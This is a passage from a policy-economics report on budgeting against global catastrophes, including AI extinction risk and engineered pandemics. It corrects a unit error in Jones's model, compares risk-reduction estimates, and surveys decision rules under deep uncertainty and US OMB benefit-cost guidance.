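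For a ten-year period, the correction divides the value of life by ten. This has the same effect on the equation as dividing the initial risk by ten, so the right answer for a 10% risk is the one Jones gives for a 1% risk.

| AI extinction risk with no spending | Best spending by Jones's equation, share of GDP a year | Best spending with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0 |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 |
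| 2% | 23.2% | 0 |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% |

If the units are made consistent and the other baseline inputs stay the same, spending is worthwhile only when the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. A rough calculation with Jones's own ranges suggests that the share of simulations in which the best amount to spend is zero rises from 33% to about 85%. But replacing Jones's 1% risk with the AI researchers' medians of 5% or 10% again justifies the very large budgets he recommends. After the correction, a 1% risk is no longer enough to justify spending, as he claims it is, and the conclusion depends on survey answers that change with the wording of the question.

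The later versions show no sign of a correction. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year can be justified in most of the cases he considers. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, reports average spending slightly above 8% of GDP and zero spending in about a third of simulations. Both figures match the draft, and consistent units would have changed them. The Australian minister Andrew Leigh cited both the 1% and the 8% in a lecture published by the Treasury as *The economics of human extinction* (2026). Officials should rerun the model with consistent units before using it.

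Jones's rough estimate, which he offers before the full model, needs the same correction. He multiplies a 1% risk by a value of life of 180 years' consumption and by an elasticity of 0.01, which means that spending 1% more lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level. This gives 1.8% of GDP a year. With a ten-year period it should be 0.18%, or about $56 billion a year at the size of the US economy in Gilson's article, which is still a large sum for AI safety. The full model gives zero, although both descriptions of how spending reduces risk look reasonable. The rough estimate is higher because a constant elasticity makes the first dollars extremely effective.

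### How much risk a dollar removes

The right size for a prevention budget depends on how much risk the spending removes, as well as on the value of survival. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner calculate that a planner acting for everyone would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever, to avoid the risk from AI, even with probabilities near the bottom of the range that experts give. They call the current underinvestment in AI safety colossal. But they compare a world with risky AI to one where AI is certain to go well, so they assume that the payment removes the whole risk. The payment they calculate is the most that complete safety would be worth, and it would be far too much for a programme that removed a tenth of the risk.

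Shulman and Thornley's assumption about effectiveness differs greatly from Jones's. US GDP is about $31 trillion a year, so $400 billion is 1.3% of it. At Jones's baseline, spending that much lowers the risk by 0.5 × (1 − 0.5^0.013) percentage points, or about 0.0045.

| Assumption | Event | Cost | Absolute reduction | Reduction per $1 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shulman and Thornley, preferred | 5 billion deaths from any of three causes within ten years | $400 billion | 0.5 points | 0.00125 points |
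| Shulman and Thornley, minimum | The same | $400 billion | 0.1 points | 0.00025 points |
| *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, highest survey baseline | Extinction from an engineered pandemic within a century | $250 billion | 0.02 points | 0.00008 points |
| Jones, baseline | Extinction from AI within ten years | $400 billion | 0.0045 points | 0.00001 points |

Shulman and Thornley's package removes about 20 to 100 times as much risk per dollar as Jones's. Some of the gap arises because Shulman and Thornley count events that kill 5 billion people, from three causes, while Jones counts only extinction from one cause, which is less likely. But the baseline risks, 1.85% and 1%, are too close to explain the rest. Spending $400 billion removes 5% to 27% of the baseline risk in Shulman and Thornley's paper and less than 0.5% in Jones's.

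Both papers could be right about the amounts they discuss if the first measures are far more effective than the later ones. Jones assumes an effect for spending an entire year's GDP and a smooth curve from there back to zero spending, so the first billion dollars reduces risk only slightly more than the thousandth billion. If the first $400 billion instead removed 0.1 percentage points of risk and the remaining $30 trillion removed another 0.15, a year's GDP would still lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%, as Jones assumes, and the first $400 billion would be as effective as Shulman and Thornley's minimum. Their preferred estimate of 0.5 points can't be reconciled with Jones in this way, because Jones thinks 0.5 points is the most that any amount of spending could remove.

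This shape is plausible for a field that has received little money, but if AI safety depends on a few difficult discoveries, the first billions spent may achieve almost nothing. Lashkari adds that it is unclear what the investment would consist of, since most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how fast companies develop it. A rule that delayed a dangerous system might reduce risk more than any research budget. Its main downside would be the lost benefits of AI, which neither calculation includes.

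Another way to test these budgets is to compare them with what governments actually spend. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, accepts Jones's view that society should invest much more against AI risk, but points out that the United States spends little on asteroid defence, which addresses a comparable danger. She estimates that this defence cost at most $3 billion over ten years and halved the very small risk of a strike that destroys the country, lowering it by 0.0012 percentage points over a decade. That saves about 4,000 lives on average, so the spending implies a value of about $750,000 per life, a tenth of Jones's figure. She suggests that people may not value extinction as the sum of individual deaths, or may not understand small probabilities. Countries may also wait for others to pay. But her calculation also depends on an assumed risk reduction. If the programme had removed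 5% of the risk instead of half, the implied value of a life would be $7.5 million, and spending would match the usual standard.

### Varying the baseline and the relative reduction

An analyst who can't defend a single baseline or a single effect can calculate the benefit for a range of both. The table below shows the results for the United States. For engineered pathogens and AI, a catastrophe means an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity. The loss from each is 34 million American deaths valued at $14 million each, or $354 trillion in present value after discounting for ten years at 3%. The Covid-sized row uses the $16 trillion loss without discounting, because costs and benefits would both arrive year by year.

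The pathogen baselines assume that the risk forecast by 2100 is spread evenly over time. The forecasts come from the superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament and from Metaculus, where Shulman and Thornley found an implied probability of 7.6% by 2100. For AI, each baseline is the group's forecast for 2030 plus six years' worth of the risk the group expected between 2030 and 2100. The last two AI rows use the 2026 expert panel's forecasts for slow progress (AI is still an assistant in 2030) and fast progress (AI at least matches the best humans in 2030).

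The middle columns show the most a programme could cost over ten years and still break even. The last column shows the relative risk reduction at which Shulman and Thornley's budgets of $300 billion for biological threats and $10 billion for AI would break even.

| Danger and source of baseline | Ten-year baseline | 1% cut | 5% cut | 20% cut | Cut needed for the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
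| Pathogens, superforecasters | 0.10% | $4 billion | $18 billion | $71 billion | 85% |
| Pathogens, experts | 0.39% | $14 billion | $69 billion | $276 billion | 22% |
| Pathogens, Metaculus | 1.0% | $35 billion | $177 billion | $708 billion | 8% |
| Covid-sized pandemic, one a century | 10% | $16 billion | $80 billion | $320 billion | 19% |
| AI, superforecasters | 0.19% | $7 billion | $34 billion | $135 billion | 1.5% |
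| AI, experts in 2022 | 1.4% | $50 billion | $248 billion | $991 billion | 0.2% |
| AI, experts in 2026, slow progress | 0.25% | $9 billion | $44 billion | $177 billion | 1.1% |
| AI, experts in 2026, fast progress | 1.8% | $64 billion | $319 billion | $1,274 billion | 0.16% |

Whether the benefits of the $300 billion pandemic budget exceed its cost depends heavily on the baseline risk. If the measures remove 20% of the risk, the budget fails this test on the superforecasters' forecast, narrowly fails on the experts' and passes easily on Metaculus's. It also passes on the historical rate of Covid-sized pandemics alone, so a government that believes in the 20% cut can approve it without choosing between the forecasts. If the government thinks the cut is closer to 5%, the budget fails in every pandemic row, though a cheaper selection of the best measures might pass. The benefits of reducing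 ordinary and engineered pandemic risk can also be added together. At a 10% cut, the Covid-sized row contributes $160 billion and the experts' pathogen row $138 billion, which together almost cover the cost.

These figures understate the benefit of preventing the worst events because they count only a tenth of Americans as dying. If we instead count extinction as killing everyone and other catastrophes as killing a tenth, the experts' pathogen figure becomes about four times as large, and the cut in risk needed to justify the budget falls from 22% to about 5%. The superforecasters' figure hardly changes, because they thought extinction from a pathogen was extremely unlikely. For almost any plausible effect of the biological budget, whether it is justified therefore depends on which group's extinction forecasts are used.

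For AI, the baseline matters less at a budget of $10 billion. It changes the result only if the money removes between about 0.16% and 1.5% of the risk; the budget fails in all four AI rows below that range and passes in all four above it. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $10 billion removes about 0.011% of the risk, so the budget fails in every row, even if extinctions are counted in full. If it is as effective as Shulman and Thornley suppose, it passes in every row. The result therefore depends less on the forecasters' dispute over AI risk than on what $10 billion of safety research would achieve, which they were not asked.

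A much larger AI budget of 1% of GDP a year, which Jones regards as the minimum in most cases, would cost about $3.1 trillion over ten years. That is more than the total loss expected from AI on the superforecasters' baseline or in the slow scenario, so the spending would fail a benefit-cost test in both cases even if it eliminated the risk. In the fast scenario, it would have to remove about half of the risk to break even. Counting extinctions in full lowers the risk reduction needed on the 2022 experts' baseline from 63% to about 19%, but the expected loss on the superforecasters' baseline is still less than the cost.

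Faster AI progress raises the risk but leaves less time to reduce it. Moving from the slow to the fast scenario raises the ten-year baseline about sevenfold. But 1.0 of the 1.8 points of risk in the fast scenario falls before the end of 2030, when a research programme that starts now may have achieved little. Jones's model leaves out this timing problem, because it assumes that spending a year's GDP removes the same share of the risk whether the danger is five years away or twenty. If a $10 billion programme began to work only after 2030, it would have to remove about 0.35% of the remaining risk, instead of 0.16% of the whole. A government that expects fast progress therefore has a reason to spend more, and to spend it first on measures that could work within four years.

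## Decision rules when no probability can be defended

Whether the prevention budgets above pass a benefit-cost test depends on a baseline probability that experts dispute. Economists and decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, and one example shows how they differ. In the invented country, a catastrophe in the next ten years would kill 1 million people, a loss of $10 trillion at $10 million per statistical life. Its probability lies somewhere between 0.01% and 5%, and nobody can defend a narrower range. A safeguard costs $50 billion and would halve the risk. Ignoring discounting and economic losses, the expected benefit is $0.5 billion at the bottom of the range and $250 billion at the top. The safeguard breaks even at a baseline of 1%.

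### Averaging over the possible probabilities

An analyst can treat the probability as an uncertain quantity, give each possible value a weight and take the weighted average. As with an uncertain risk reduction, only this average matters for a single decision. The rule allows an ordinary benefit-cost calculation under deep uncertainty, but someone has to choose the weights.

Two common ways of expressing ignorance about a probability give opposite answers. The first spreads weight evenly over the range, so 1% to 2% counts as much as 3% to 4%. The second gives equal weight to each factor of ten, so 0.01% to 0.1% counts as much as 0.1% to 1%.

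| Weights | Mean probability | Benefit | Buy the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even over the range | 2.5% | $125 billion | Yes |
| Equal for each factor of ten | 0.8% | $40 billion | No |

Even with the second set of weights, probabilities above 1% contribute 80% of the mean, though they get only 26% of the weight. Doubling the upper limit to 10% raises the benefit from $40 billion to $72 billion, which is enough for the safeguard to pass. Doubling the lower limit to 0.02% raises the benefit only to $45 billion. The evidence for the upper limit therefore deserves the most scrutiny.

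These figures assume that the safeguard halves the risk whatever the baseline. It may be less effective when the risk is high, for example if the risk is high because the technology is hard to control. If the safeguard halves risks below 1% but reduces larger ones by only a fifth, the $40 billion benefit falls to $21 billion.

### The dismal theorem

The loss in the example is fixed at $10 trillion. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman 2009) considers catastrophes whose size has no known upper limit. Its "dismal theorem" concerns how much people would give up today for one more guaranteed unit of consumption in the future.

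An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people who consume little. If c is future consumption as a share of today's, economists often set the value of an extra unit, called marginal utility, at c^(−η), where η measures risk aversion. If η is 2, an extra unit is worth four times as much after consumption halves and 10,000 times as much after it falls by 99%. The analyst needs the average of c^(−η) over all possible futures.

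Consumption c can be written as e^y, where y is its growth. Marginal utility is then e^(−ηy), which rises exponentially as y becomes more negative. If y follows a normal distribution whose spread the analyst knows, terrible outcomes are so unlikely that average marginal utility is finite. In practice, the analyst has to estimate the spread from limited data. Averaging over all the spreads that the data allow turns the normal distribution into a Student-t distribution, whose tail shrinks only as a power of y. Marginal utility eventually rises faster than this tail shrinks, so its average is infinite. More data make the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data makes the average finite.

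Taken literally, this means that society should give up almost everything to make the future slightly safer, which Weitzman does not recommend. He sets a minimum level of consumption, derived from λ, a larger version of the value of a statistical life. λ is what people would pay per unit of reduction in the probability that civilisation ends, measured in multiples of consumption per person. In its final form, the theorem states that the average grows without limit as λ does. Once the analyst picks a λ, the average is finite, but the answer depends on that choice.

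With η at 2, his equations imply that people would give up a share λq/(1 + λq) of their consumption to remove a probability q that civilisation ends.

| Probability removed | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% |
| 5% | 83% | 98% |

These are payments for complete safety. Even with λ at 1,000, the right budget depends on how much of the risk the money removes. If the risk is 0.5%, removing half of it is worth 71% of consumption, but removing a hundredth of it is worth only 5%.

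Weitzman concludes only that analysts who cut off the tail should have to justify doing so. He says the theorem might also apply to pandemics, biotechnology and runaway computer systems, among other dangers, although he considers climate change more worrying. He thinks the theorem matters less for large asteroids, because astronomers know much more about how often they hit.

### Replies to Weitzman

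Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, objects that infinite marginal utility has absurd consequences. For example, society would pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were 1 in 10^1,000,000. He also shows that a fat tail makes the average infinite only if it is fat enough for the assumed level of risk aversion.

To test this, Nordhaus fitted a power law to large falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. The exponent was about 4.2 for all such falls and 2.4 for the most extreme. He calculates that with an exponent of 3, the average would be infinite only if η were at least 4, which is more risk aversion than economists normally assume. But the threshold should be 3, because his fitted exponents describe the chance of a fall larger than a given size, while his formula needs the exponent of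 the probability density, which is one lower. With the 2.4 exponent, the threshold is within the range economists commonly use. Wars and oil shocks in single countries are also weak evidence about a global catastrophe.

His most useful objection for a budget decision is that the theorem does not include the effect of any policy. An enormous expected loss justifies a programme only if the programme reduces that loss. If nothing could stop the worst asteroids, for example, the damage they might do would be irrelevant to the choice of asteroid defences.

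Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the tail may be fat but puts a limit on marginal utility, arguing that very low consumption is extremely bad but not infinitely bad. He compares a thin-tailed and a fat-tailed distribution of global warming, each with about a 10% chance of exceeding 4.5°C. He deliberately assumes severe damage, with 10°C of warming destroying 91% of consumption. The table shows average marginal utility, calculated from his formulas with η = 2. Without warming, it would be 1.

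| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 6°C | 11.2 | 9.0 |
| 10°C | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15°C | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| No limit | 13.0 | Infinite |

With a limit at 6°C, the thin-tailed distribution justifies more spending than the fat-tailed one because it gives more weight to moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck is therefore right that a fat tail does not by itself justify a larger budget. But the last column also supports Weitzman, since the fat-tailed result keeps rising with the limit and the analyst has little basis for choosing a limit.

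Later tests have not settled the matter. Anthoff and Tol (2021), in *Testing the Dismal Theorem*, ran three well-known climate models 100,000 times each and examined the estimated damage from emitting more carbon dioxide. The average damage is finite in two of the models, but in the third the damage distribution has a tail fat enough to make the average infinite when the discount rate is low.

Counting only people alive now, at a fixed value per statistical life, avoids the infinity. The invented country has 50 million people, so the value of lives lost there cannot exceed $500 trillion. Like Pindyck's limit, this makes the calculation possible by assuming an answer to the question that Weitzman thought nobody could answer.

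### Planning for the worst case

Under the maximin rule, a decision-maker chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities. Applied literally, the rule would lead the country to reject the safeguard in the example, because the catastrophe could still happen and the country would also have spent $50 billion. The country would adopt only a measure that made the catastrophe impossible, and would pay up to $10 trillion for it.

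A milder version compares expected losses at the highest catastrophe probability in the range. At 5%, the safeguard is worth $250 billion and passes easily. But its effect is also uncertain, and could range from removing none of the risk to removing half. In the worst case it removes none, so the safeguard fails again. The result therefore depends on whether the analyst assumes the worst only about the probability of catastrophe or also about the safeguard's effect.

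The legal scholar Cass Sunstein thinks maximin is usually a terrible rule for regulators. Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, describes four conditions under which it can be attractive:

- The worst case is very bad and fairly likely.
- The worst case is very unlikely, but so bad that preventing it still passes on expected value.
- The probability distribution has a fat tail.
- Nobody can assign probabilities at all, a situation that he calls Knightian uncertainty.

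Ordinary benefit-cost analysis can already justify prevention under the first two conditions, so maximin adds something only under the last two. Even there, Sunstein warns, preventing the worst case may be very costly or may rule out a "miracle", meaning a small or unknown chance of an enormous benefit. Suppose the safeguard also blocked research with a 1% chance of a discovery worth $20 trillion. The country would give up an expected $200 billion, and the safeguard would break even only at the very top of the range. This objection matters for AI because a strict limit on development could prevent both a disaster and major medical advances.

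Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, returns to the problem and mentions AI as a possible case. He describes his concluding paragraphs as a "(mildly desperate) request for help", especially from decision theorists.

### Policies that hold up across scenarios

Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed robust decision making, which looks for a policy that performs tolerably under many assumptions. Analysts start with a proposed policy and run a model of its results hundreds or thousands of times, varying the uncertain inputs. They look for the combinations of inputs that make the policy fail, revise it to work better under those conditions and test it again. The revised policy often starts with a modest step and includes a plan to do more if certain warning signs appear.

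In the example, suppose the government could instead spend $10 billion now to cut the risk by 10%. If a warning sign appeared, it would spend another $45 billion and bring the total cut to 45%. Assume for now that the sign appears only if the baseline is 5%. The table shows net benefits.

| Baseline | Do nothing | Full safeguard now | Staged plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0 | −$49.5 billion | −$9.9 billion |
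| 0.2% | 0 | −$40 billion | −$8 billion |
| 1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | $200 billion | $170 billion |
| Largest regret | $200 billion | $49.5 billion | $30 billion |

Regret is the gap between an option's result and the best result available in the same scenario. The staged plan comes close to the best option in every scenario, so it has the smallest maximum regret. This advantage depends on a warning appearing. If the baseline is 5% and no warning appears, the plan gains only $40 billion and its regret rises to $160 billion. Warnings about AI may come too late, because trials like Active Site's lag behind the newest models.

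The choice of scenarios can also involve an unstated judgment about probability. If the analysts leave out the 5% row as too far-fetched, doing nothing is at least as good as the other options in every remaining row.

Finding the conditions under which an option fails is informative even if nobody accepts the final ranking. The full safeguard fails whenever it lowers the risk by less than 0.5 percentage points. If it removes less than a tenth of the risk, it fails at every baseline in the range. Further argument about the baseline would then not change the result, though the analysts would still need evidence of how much the safeguard reduces the risk.

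### What better estimates are worth

Before spending $50 billion, the government could pay for research. Information has a money value if it might change the decision. That value is the average gain from choosing with the information instead of without it.

With equal weight on each factor of ten in probability, the government would not buy the safeguard, because the average benefit of $40 billion is less than the cost. If a perfect study could reveal the true probability, there is a 26% chance that it would be above 1%. The government would then buy the safeguard, for an average net gain of $74 billion, so the study is worth 0.26 × $74 billion, or about $19 billion. With weight spread evenly over the probability itself, the government would buy the safeguard even without the study. The study would help only by preventing the purchase when the probability is below 1%, and it would be worth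 $4.9 billion.

Real studies make mistakes. Under the first set of weights, a study that correctly classifies the risk as above or below 1% four times out of five is worth $9.6 billion. A study that is right three times out of five is worth nothing because it could not change the decision. Even after a high-risk result, the safeguard's average benefit would remain slightly below its cost.

Waiting a year for the study also loses a tenth of the safeguard's benefit if the risk is spread evenly over the decade. With the first set of weights, this delay reduces the value of the perfect study from $19 billion to $16 billion. With even weights, waiting would be a mistake, because the country gains $75 billion on average by buying the safeguard at once but only $68 billion by waiting a year and then choosing perfectly.

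Research on the safeguard may be a better investment. If the safeguard is equally likely to remove 10% or 90% of the risk, the average is still 50%. With equal weight on each factor of ten in the baseline probability, finding out which figure is correct would be worth $11 billion, even if the baseline remained just as uncertain. Unlike a catastrophe, a safeguard can often be tested in parts. An experiment that cost $1.9 million, as the Active Site trial did, would be worthwhile if it had a 1 in 5,000 chance of settling the question.

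These values depend on the same indefensible weights as the average. But a good study is worth billions under either set of weights, so a government can justify the research without agreeing on the probability. It should not delay the safeguard to wait for the research unless it can also justify the weights.

### Several catastrophes at once

All these rules consider one catastrophe at a time. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that this can lead to overspending when the measures are large relative to the economy.

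In the simplest case, two catastrophes are certain to happen in the future unless society prevents them. Each would halve consumption, so both would leave a quarter of it. Preventing either one costs 35% of consumption, now and in the future. With η at 2 and no discounting, people would give up to 40% of consumption to prevent one of them, so each measure passes a benefit-cost test when evaluated on its own.

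| Choice | Welfare (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| Prevent neither | −5.00 |
| Prevent one | −4.62 |
| Prevent both | −4.73 |

The best choice is to prevent exactly one of the two catastrophes. Paying to prevent one leaves people poorer, so paying to prevent the other is a greater sacrifice. People would therefore give up 60% of consumption to prevent both, not 80%. Once they have prevented the first, preventing the second is worth only 33% of their remaining consumption, less than the 35% it costs.

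The threat of a second catastrophe also increases what people would pay to prevent the first. They would pay 33% if only the first threatened and 40% if both did, because with two threats they expect to be poorer and to need the consumption more.

For any number of catastrophes, Martin and Pindyck convert each measure's benefit and cost from shares of consumption into proportional changes in utility, B and K. The best set of measures is the one with the largest value of

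(1 + sum of the Bs) / (product of the (1 + K)s)

Because benefits add while costs multiply, choosing the best single measure first and then adding others can miss the best combination. In one of their examples, the first measure has a benefit (B) of 1 and a cost (K) of 0.5, and two others each have B = 0.6 and K = 0.25. The first scores 1.33 alone, more than either of the others alone, and all three together score 1.37. The other two without the first score 1.41, the highest of any combination.

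They also apply the rule to rough estimates for seven dangers: a very deadly virus, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Every measure passes a benefit-cost test when assessed alone, but with η at 2, society should prevent all of the dangers except climate change and earthquakes. With η at 4, it should prevent a climate catastrophe but not bioterrorism, storms or earthquakes. Higher risk aversion (a higher η) favours measures against rare but very severe events.

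The interaction hardly matters for most of the budgets considered so far. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year, so a government can judge it separately from other measures of similar size, as long as there are not too many. The interaction does matter for spending on the scale of Jones's 15.8%. With η at 2, if people would give up 20% of consumption for one programme and the government adopts it, a second programme's benefit must exceed its cost by at least 25%, both measured in utility.

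The same method works for programmes that only reduce a risk. In Martin and Pindyck's full model, where catastrophes occur at random, halving the rate of a catastrophe gives half the utility benefit B of eliminating it. If eliminating it is worth 40% of consumption, halving its rate is worth 25%. To use this result, an analyst must already know how much each programme lowers the rate and what it costs.

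## What United States guidance allows

American officials cannot choose freely among these decision rules. Two documents from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) set out how agencies should compare benefits and costs. Circular A-4 covers regulations, such as a rule that makes DNA suppliers check their customers, and Circular A-94 covers spending, such as a reserve of vaccine factories. Most of the large budgets for preventing catastrophes, including Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion package, would come under A-94.

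Executive Order 12866, which predates A-4, has required agencies to assess the costs and benefits of their major regulations since 1993, as Robinson notes in *Guidance Is Not Enough*. A-4 applies to "economically significant" rules, which are generally those that affect the economy by at least $100 million a year, according to Graham in *OMB's Circular No. A-4, New Guidelines for the Conduct of Regulatory Analysis*. The executive order binds agencies but not Congress, so a law that itself restricted AI models would not need this analysis.

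### The versions in force

OMB issued Circular A-4 in 2003 and rewrote it in November 2023. The new version applied to proposed rules from March 2024 and to the remaining final rules from January 2025 (Febrizio, Hay and Xie 2025, *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*). At the end of January 2025, the White House ordered OMB to bring back the 2003 text as part of Executive Order 14192 on deregulation, and OMB did so in February.

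The 2003 text remains the standard at the end of 2026, and agencies still have to analyse their rules. In October, the Environmental Protection Agency published its *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Additional Reconsideration Standards of Performance* (2026), which covers oil and gas. In November, Speck's *Tax and Transfer Rules Should Be Exempt from White House Mandates* (2026) reported a proposal to exempt tax rules from the requirement.

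OMB also replaced the 1992 version of *Circular A-94* in 2023. On 8 April 2025, OMB's director revoked the new version and reinstated the old one (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

These reversals change the result for catastrophe prevention even if nobody changes a probability.

| | A-4 of 2003, in force | A-4 of 2023, revoked |
|---|---|---|
| Formal probability analysis | Required for rules with yearly effects of $1 billion or more | Expected for the same rules "when feasible and appropriate" |
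| Break-even analysis | Agencies should do it if unquantified effects are likely to matter | Agencies may consider it |
| People abroad | Reported separately | May count in the main result |
| Main discount rates | 3% and 7% | 2% |
| Attitude to risk | Normally neutral | Risk aversion, where it matters |

A lower discount rate raises the value of reducing risk. Shulman and Thornley's assumed reduction in risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion at 7%, which is also the main rate for public investment in the reinstated A-94. At 2%, it would be worth about $1.04 trillion. To break even, the package therefore needs to reduce risk by 0.062 percentage points at 7% and 0.038 at 2%.

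*2026 Discount Rates for OMB Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2026) restricts its rates to leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies, which look for the cheapest way to reach a given goal. These rates do not apply to regulations or to benefit-cost analysis of public investment. An analyst could easily use the memo's real rate of 1.6% for ten-year projects by mistake, which would value the same cut at $1.08 trillion.

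Risk aversion affects the economic part of the loss. OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023) included a formula for it, based on the same kind of utility function that Weitzman used, with η at 1.4. Suppose a catastrophe has a 1% chance of halving everyone's income. The average loss is 0.5% of income, but by this formula people would give up 0.79% of income to avoid the risk, about 1.6 times the average loss. If the catastrophe took 90% of income, they would give up about four times the average loss. Under the 2003 text, an agency should normally count only the average loss and has to explain any other choice.

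The treatment of people abroad may matter most, because a global catastrophe would kill mostly people outside the United States. The 2003 text does not forbid an agency from estimating those deaths. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, suggests a compromise that would fit the 2003 text. Research indicates that Americans are willing to pay something for environmental benefits to people in other countries, though less than for benefits to other Americans. An agency could report the full foreign benefit as an upper limit, along with a smaller figure for what Americans would pay for it.

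### Expert probabilities in a federal analysis

Both versions of A-4 let agencies use expert judgement. The 2003 text recommends it for filling gaps in the evidence and mentions the Delphi method as one way to collect it. Analysts can feed the experts' probability distributions into a simulation that repeatedly draws each input at random to produce a distribution of net benefits. OMB (2003) listed this kind of formal probability analysis, for rules above a billion-dollar threshold, among the guidance's key features.

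The Environmental Protection Agency has used expert judgment to analyze a major rule. In 2006, it asked 12 experts how much a reduction in fine-particle pollution would lower death rates, then estimated the benefits of that year's air quality standard under each expert's answer. The benefits ranged from about $9 billion to $76 billion a year, and the cost was about $5.4 billion. Because the benefits exceeded the cost in every case, the agency did not have to decide how to combine the answers.

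The Environmental Protection Agency reviewed expert elicitation in its *Expert Elicitation Task Force White Paper* (2011). The task force considered elicitation useful where uncertainty is large and better data will not arrive before the decision. It also warned that elicitation records what experts believe and creates no new data. The paper discusses good practice but does not bind agency staff. The Department of Health and Human Services covers similar material in a draft paper on uncertainty analysis, which includes an appendix on formal, structured elicitation.

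These precedents would give an agency only limited support for using experts' probabilities of an engineered epidemic. The 12 experts on air pollution were interpreting decades of studies that followed real people, and their answers produced benefit estimates that differed about eightfold. When forecasters estimated the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, the middle half of their answers spanned a 200-fold range, and there were no past cases to check them against. A rule would have to cost very little for its benefits to exceed its costs at every estimate in that range.

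A-4 also has no rule for combining the estimates of experts who disagree. In the invented country, the benefit was $8.9 billion using the mean of five experts' answers and $0.9 billion using the median. An American analyst could use either and comply with the guidance, as long as the report disclosed the choice and tested the alternative. The case for the mean is stronger under A-4 because it calls for expected benefits.

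### Uncertain effects and unquantified effects

An agency first has to decide whether an effect is uncertain or difficult to quantify, a distinction OMB drew in 2023. An uncertain effect may or may not happen, but analysts know something about its probability or size, so the agency should estimate it. If the agency leaves an effect unquantified, it should explain why and describe what it knows about the effect's nature, timing and likelihood.

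A catastrophe could be classed as either an uncertain effect or an unquantified one. It counts as uncertain if experts' probabilities are accepted, since people roughly agree how bad the deaths of a tenth of Americans would be. Someone who agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor that those probabilities are too unreliable for policy would call it unquantified. The choice matters because the summary of an analysis usually leads with net benefits in dollars, which exclude unquantified effects.

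Under the 2023 version, agencies were not to leave out an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain", since a rough estimate is often more accurate than an implied zero. They were also to take particular care with highly speculative effects. Both instructions lapsed with the rest of the 2023 text. The Environmental Protection Agency has since stopped valuing avoided deaths in new clean air rules, despite having decades of epidemiology on those deaths. An agency can therefore easily leave out deaths from an event that has never happened.

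When scientists cannot agree on any probabilities, both versions allow an agency to present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. The agency should include any information that helps readers judge which scenarios are more plausible. Presenting only a worst case is not enough, because it doesn't show the average outcome. An agency therefore cannot use maximin as its main method, but the guidance gives officials no rule for choosing among the results from different scenarios.

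The law professor Daniel Farber, writing for the Center for Progressive Reform, calls OMB's guidance since 2003 vague on catastrophes whose probability nobody can quantify. Legal Planet's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and Deep Uncertainty* (2022) proposes wording to address this. Agencies could use robust decision making, or a safe minimum standard, which protects some essential level of safety unless the cost is intolerable. They could also use the α-maxmin rule, which takes a weighted average of the most pessimistic and most optimistic expected results, with a weight of α on the pessimistic one.

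In the invented country, a $50 billion safeguard was worth $250 billion at the highest probability in the range and $0.5 billion at the lowest. Under α-maxmin, the safeguard passes if α is above about 20%. A government no longer has to weigh every probability between the two ends, but it still has to choose α, and it can't base that choice on evidence about the catastrophe. The proposal also includes a reminder that agencies should check the law they are applying, since some statutes require an adequate margin of safety. This may be its most practical advice, because Congress, unlike an agency's economists, can settle how cautious to be.

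### Break-even analysis in the guidance

Agencies more often use break-even analysis. Under the 2003 text, they should work out how small the unquantified benefits could be before the rule's net benefits fell to zero. The 2023 version also suggested the method specifically for catastrophes, to find how much a rule would have to lower their probability to break even.

OMB also showed how to handle two unknowns at once, in this case how many sick days a rule prevents and what each day is worth. In its example, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and saves lives valued at $190 million, leaving a $10 million gap. The pollution also makes 100,000 people miss an average of two days of work or school a year. The rule would break even if it prevented all 200,000 missed days and each was worth $50, or if it prevented a tenth of them and each was worth $500. Plotting all such pairs gives a line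 that separates the combinations for which benefits exceed costs from those for which they fall short.

The reinstated text has no such example, but nothing in it stops an agency from using the same method.

### Counting attacks

The Department of Homeland Security has relied on break-even analysis because it can rarely estimate how many attacks a rule will prevent. OMB knew of this difficulty when it was drafting the first A-4, and its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003) asked the public how to improve the analysis of homeland security rules and how to handle emerging risks.

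In 2007, the Department of Homeland Security proposed security standards for driving licences under the REAL ID Act. It expected the standards to cost $23.1 billion over ten years, or about $2.3 billion a year. It had no estimate of how much the standards would lower the chance of an attack, so it used the losses from an attack like those of September 2001 to calculate how large the reduction would have to be to justify the cost.

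| Losses counted | Loss per attack | Break-even fall in yearly probability | Attacks the rule must prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | $64 billion | 3.6 points | One every 28 years |
| Immediate and longer-run | $375 billion | 0.6 points | One every 160 years |

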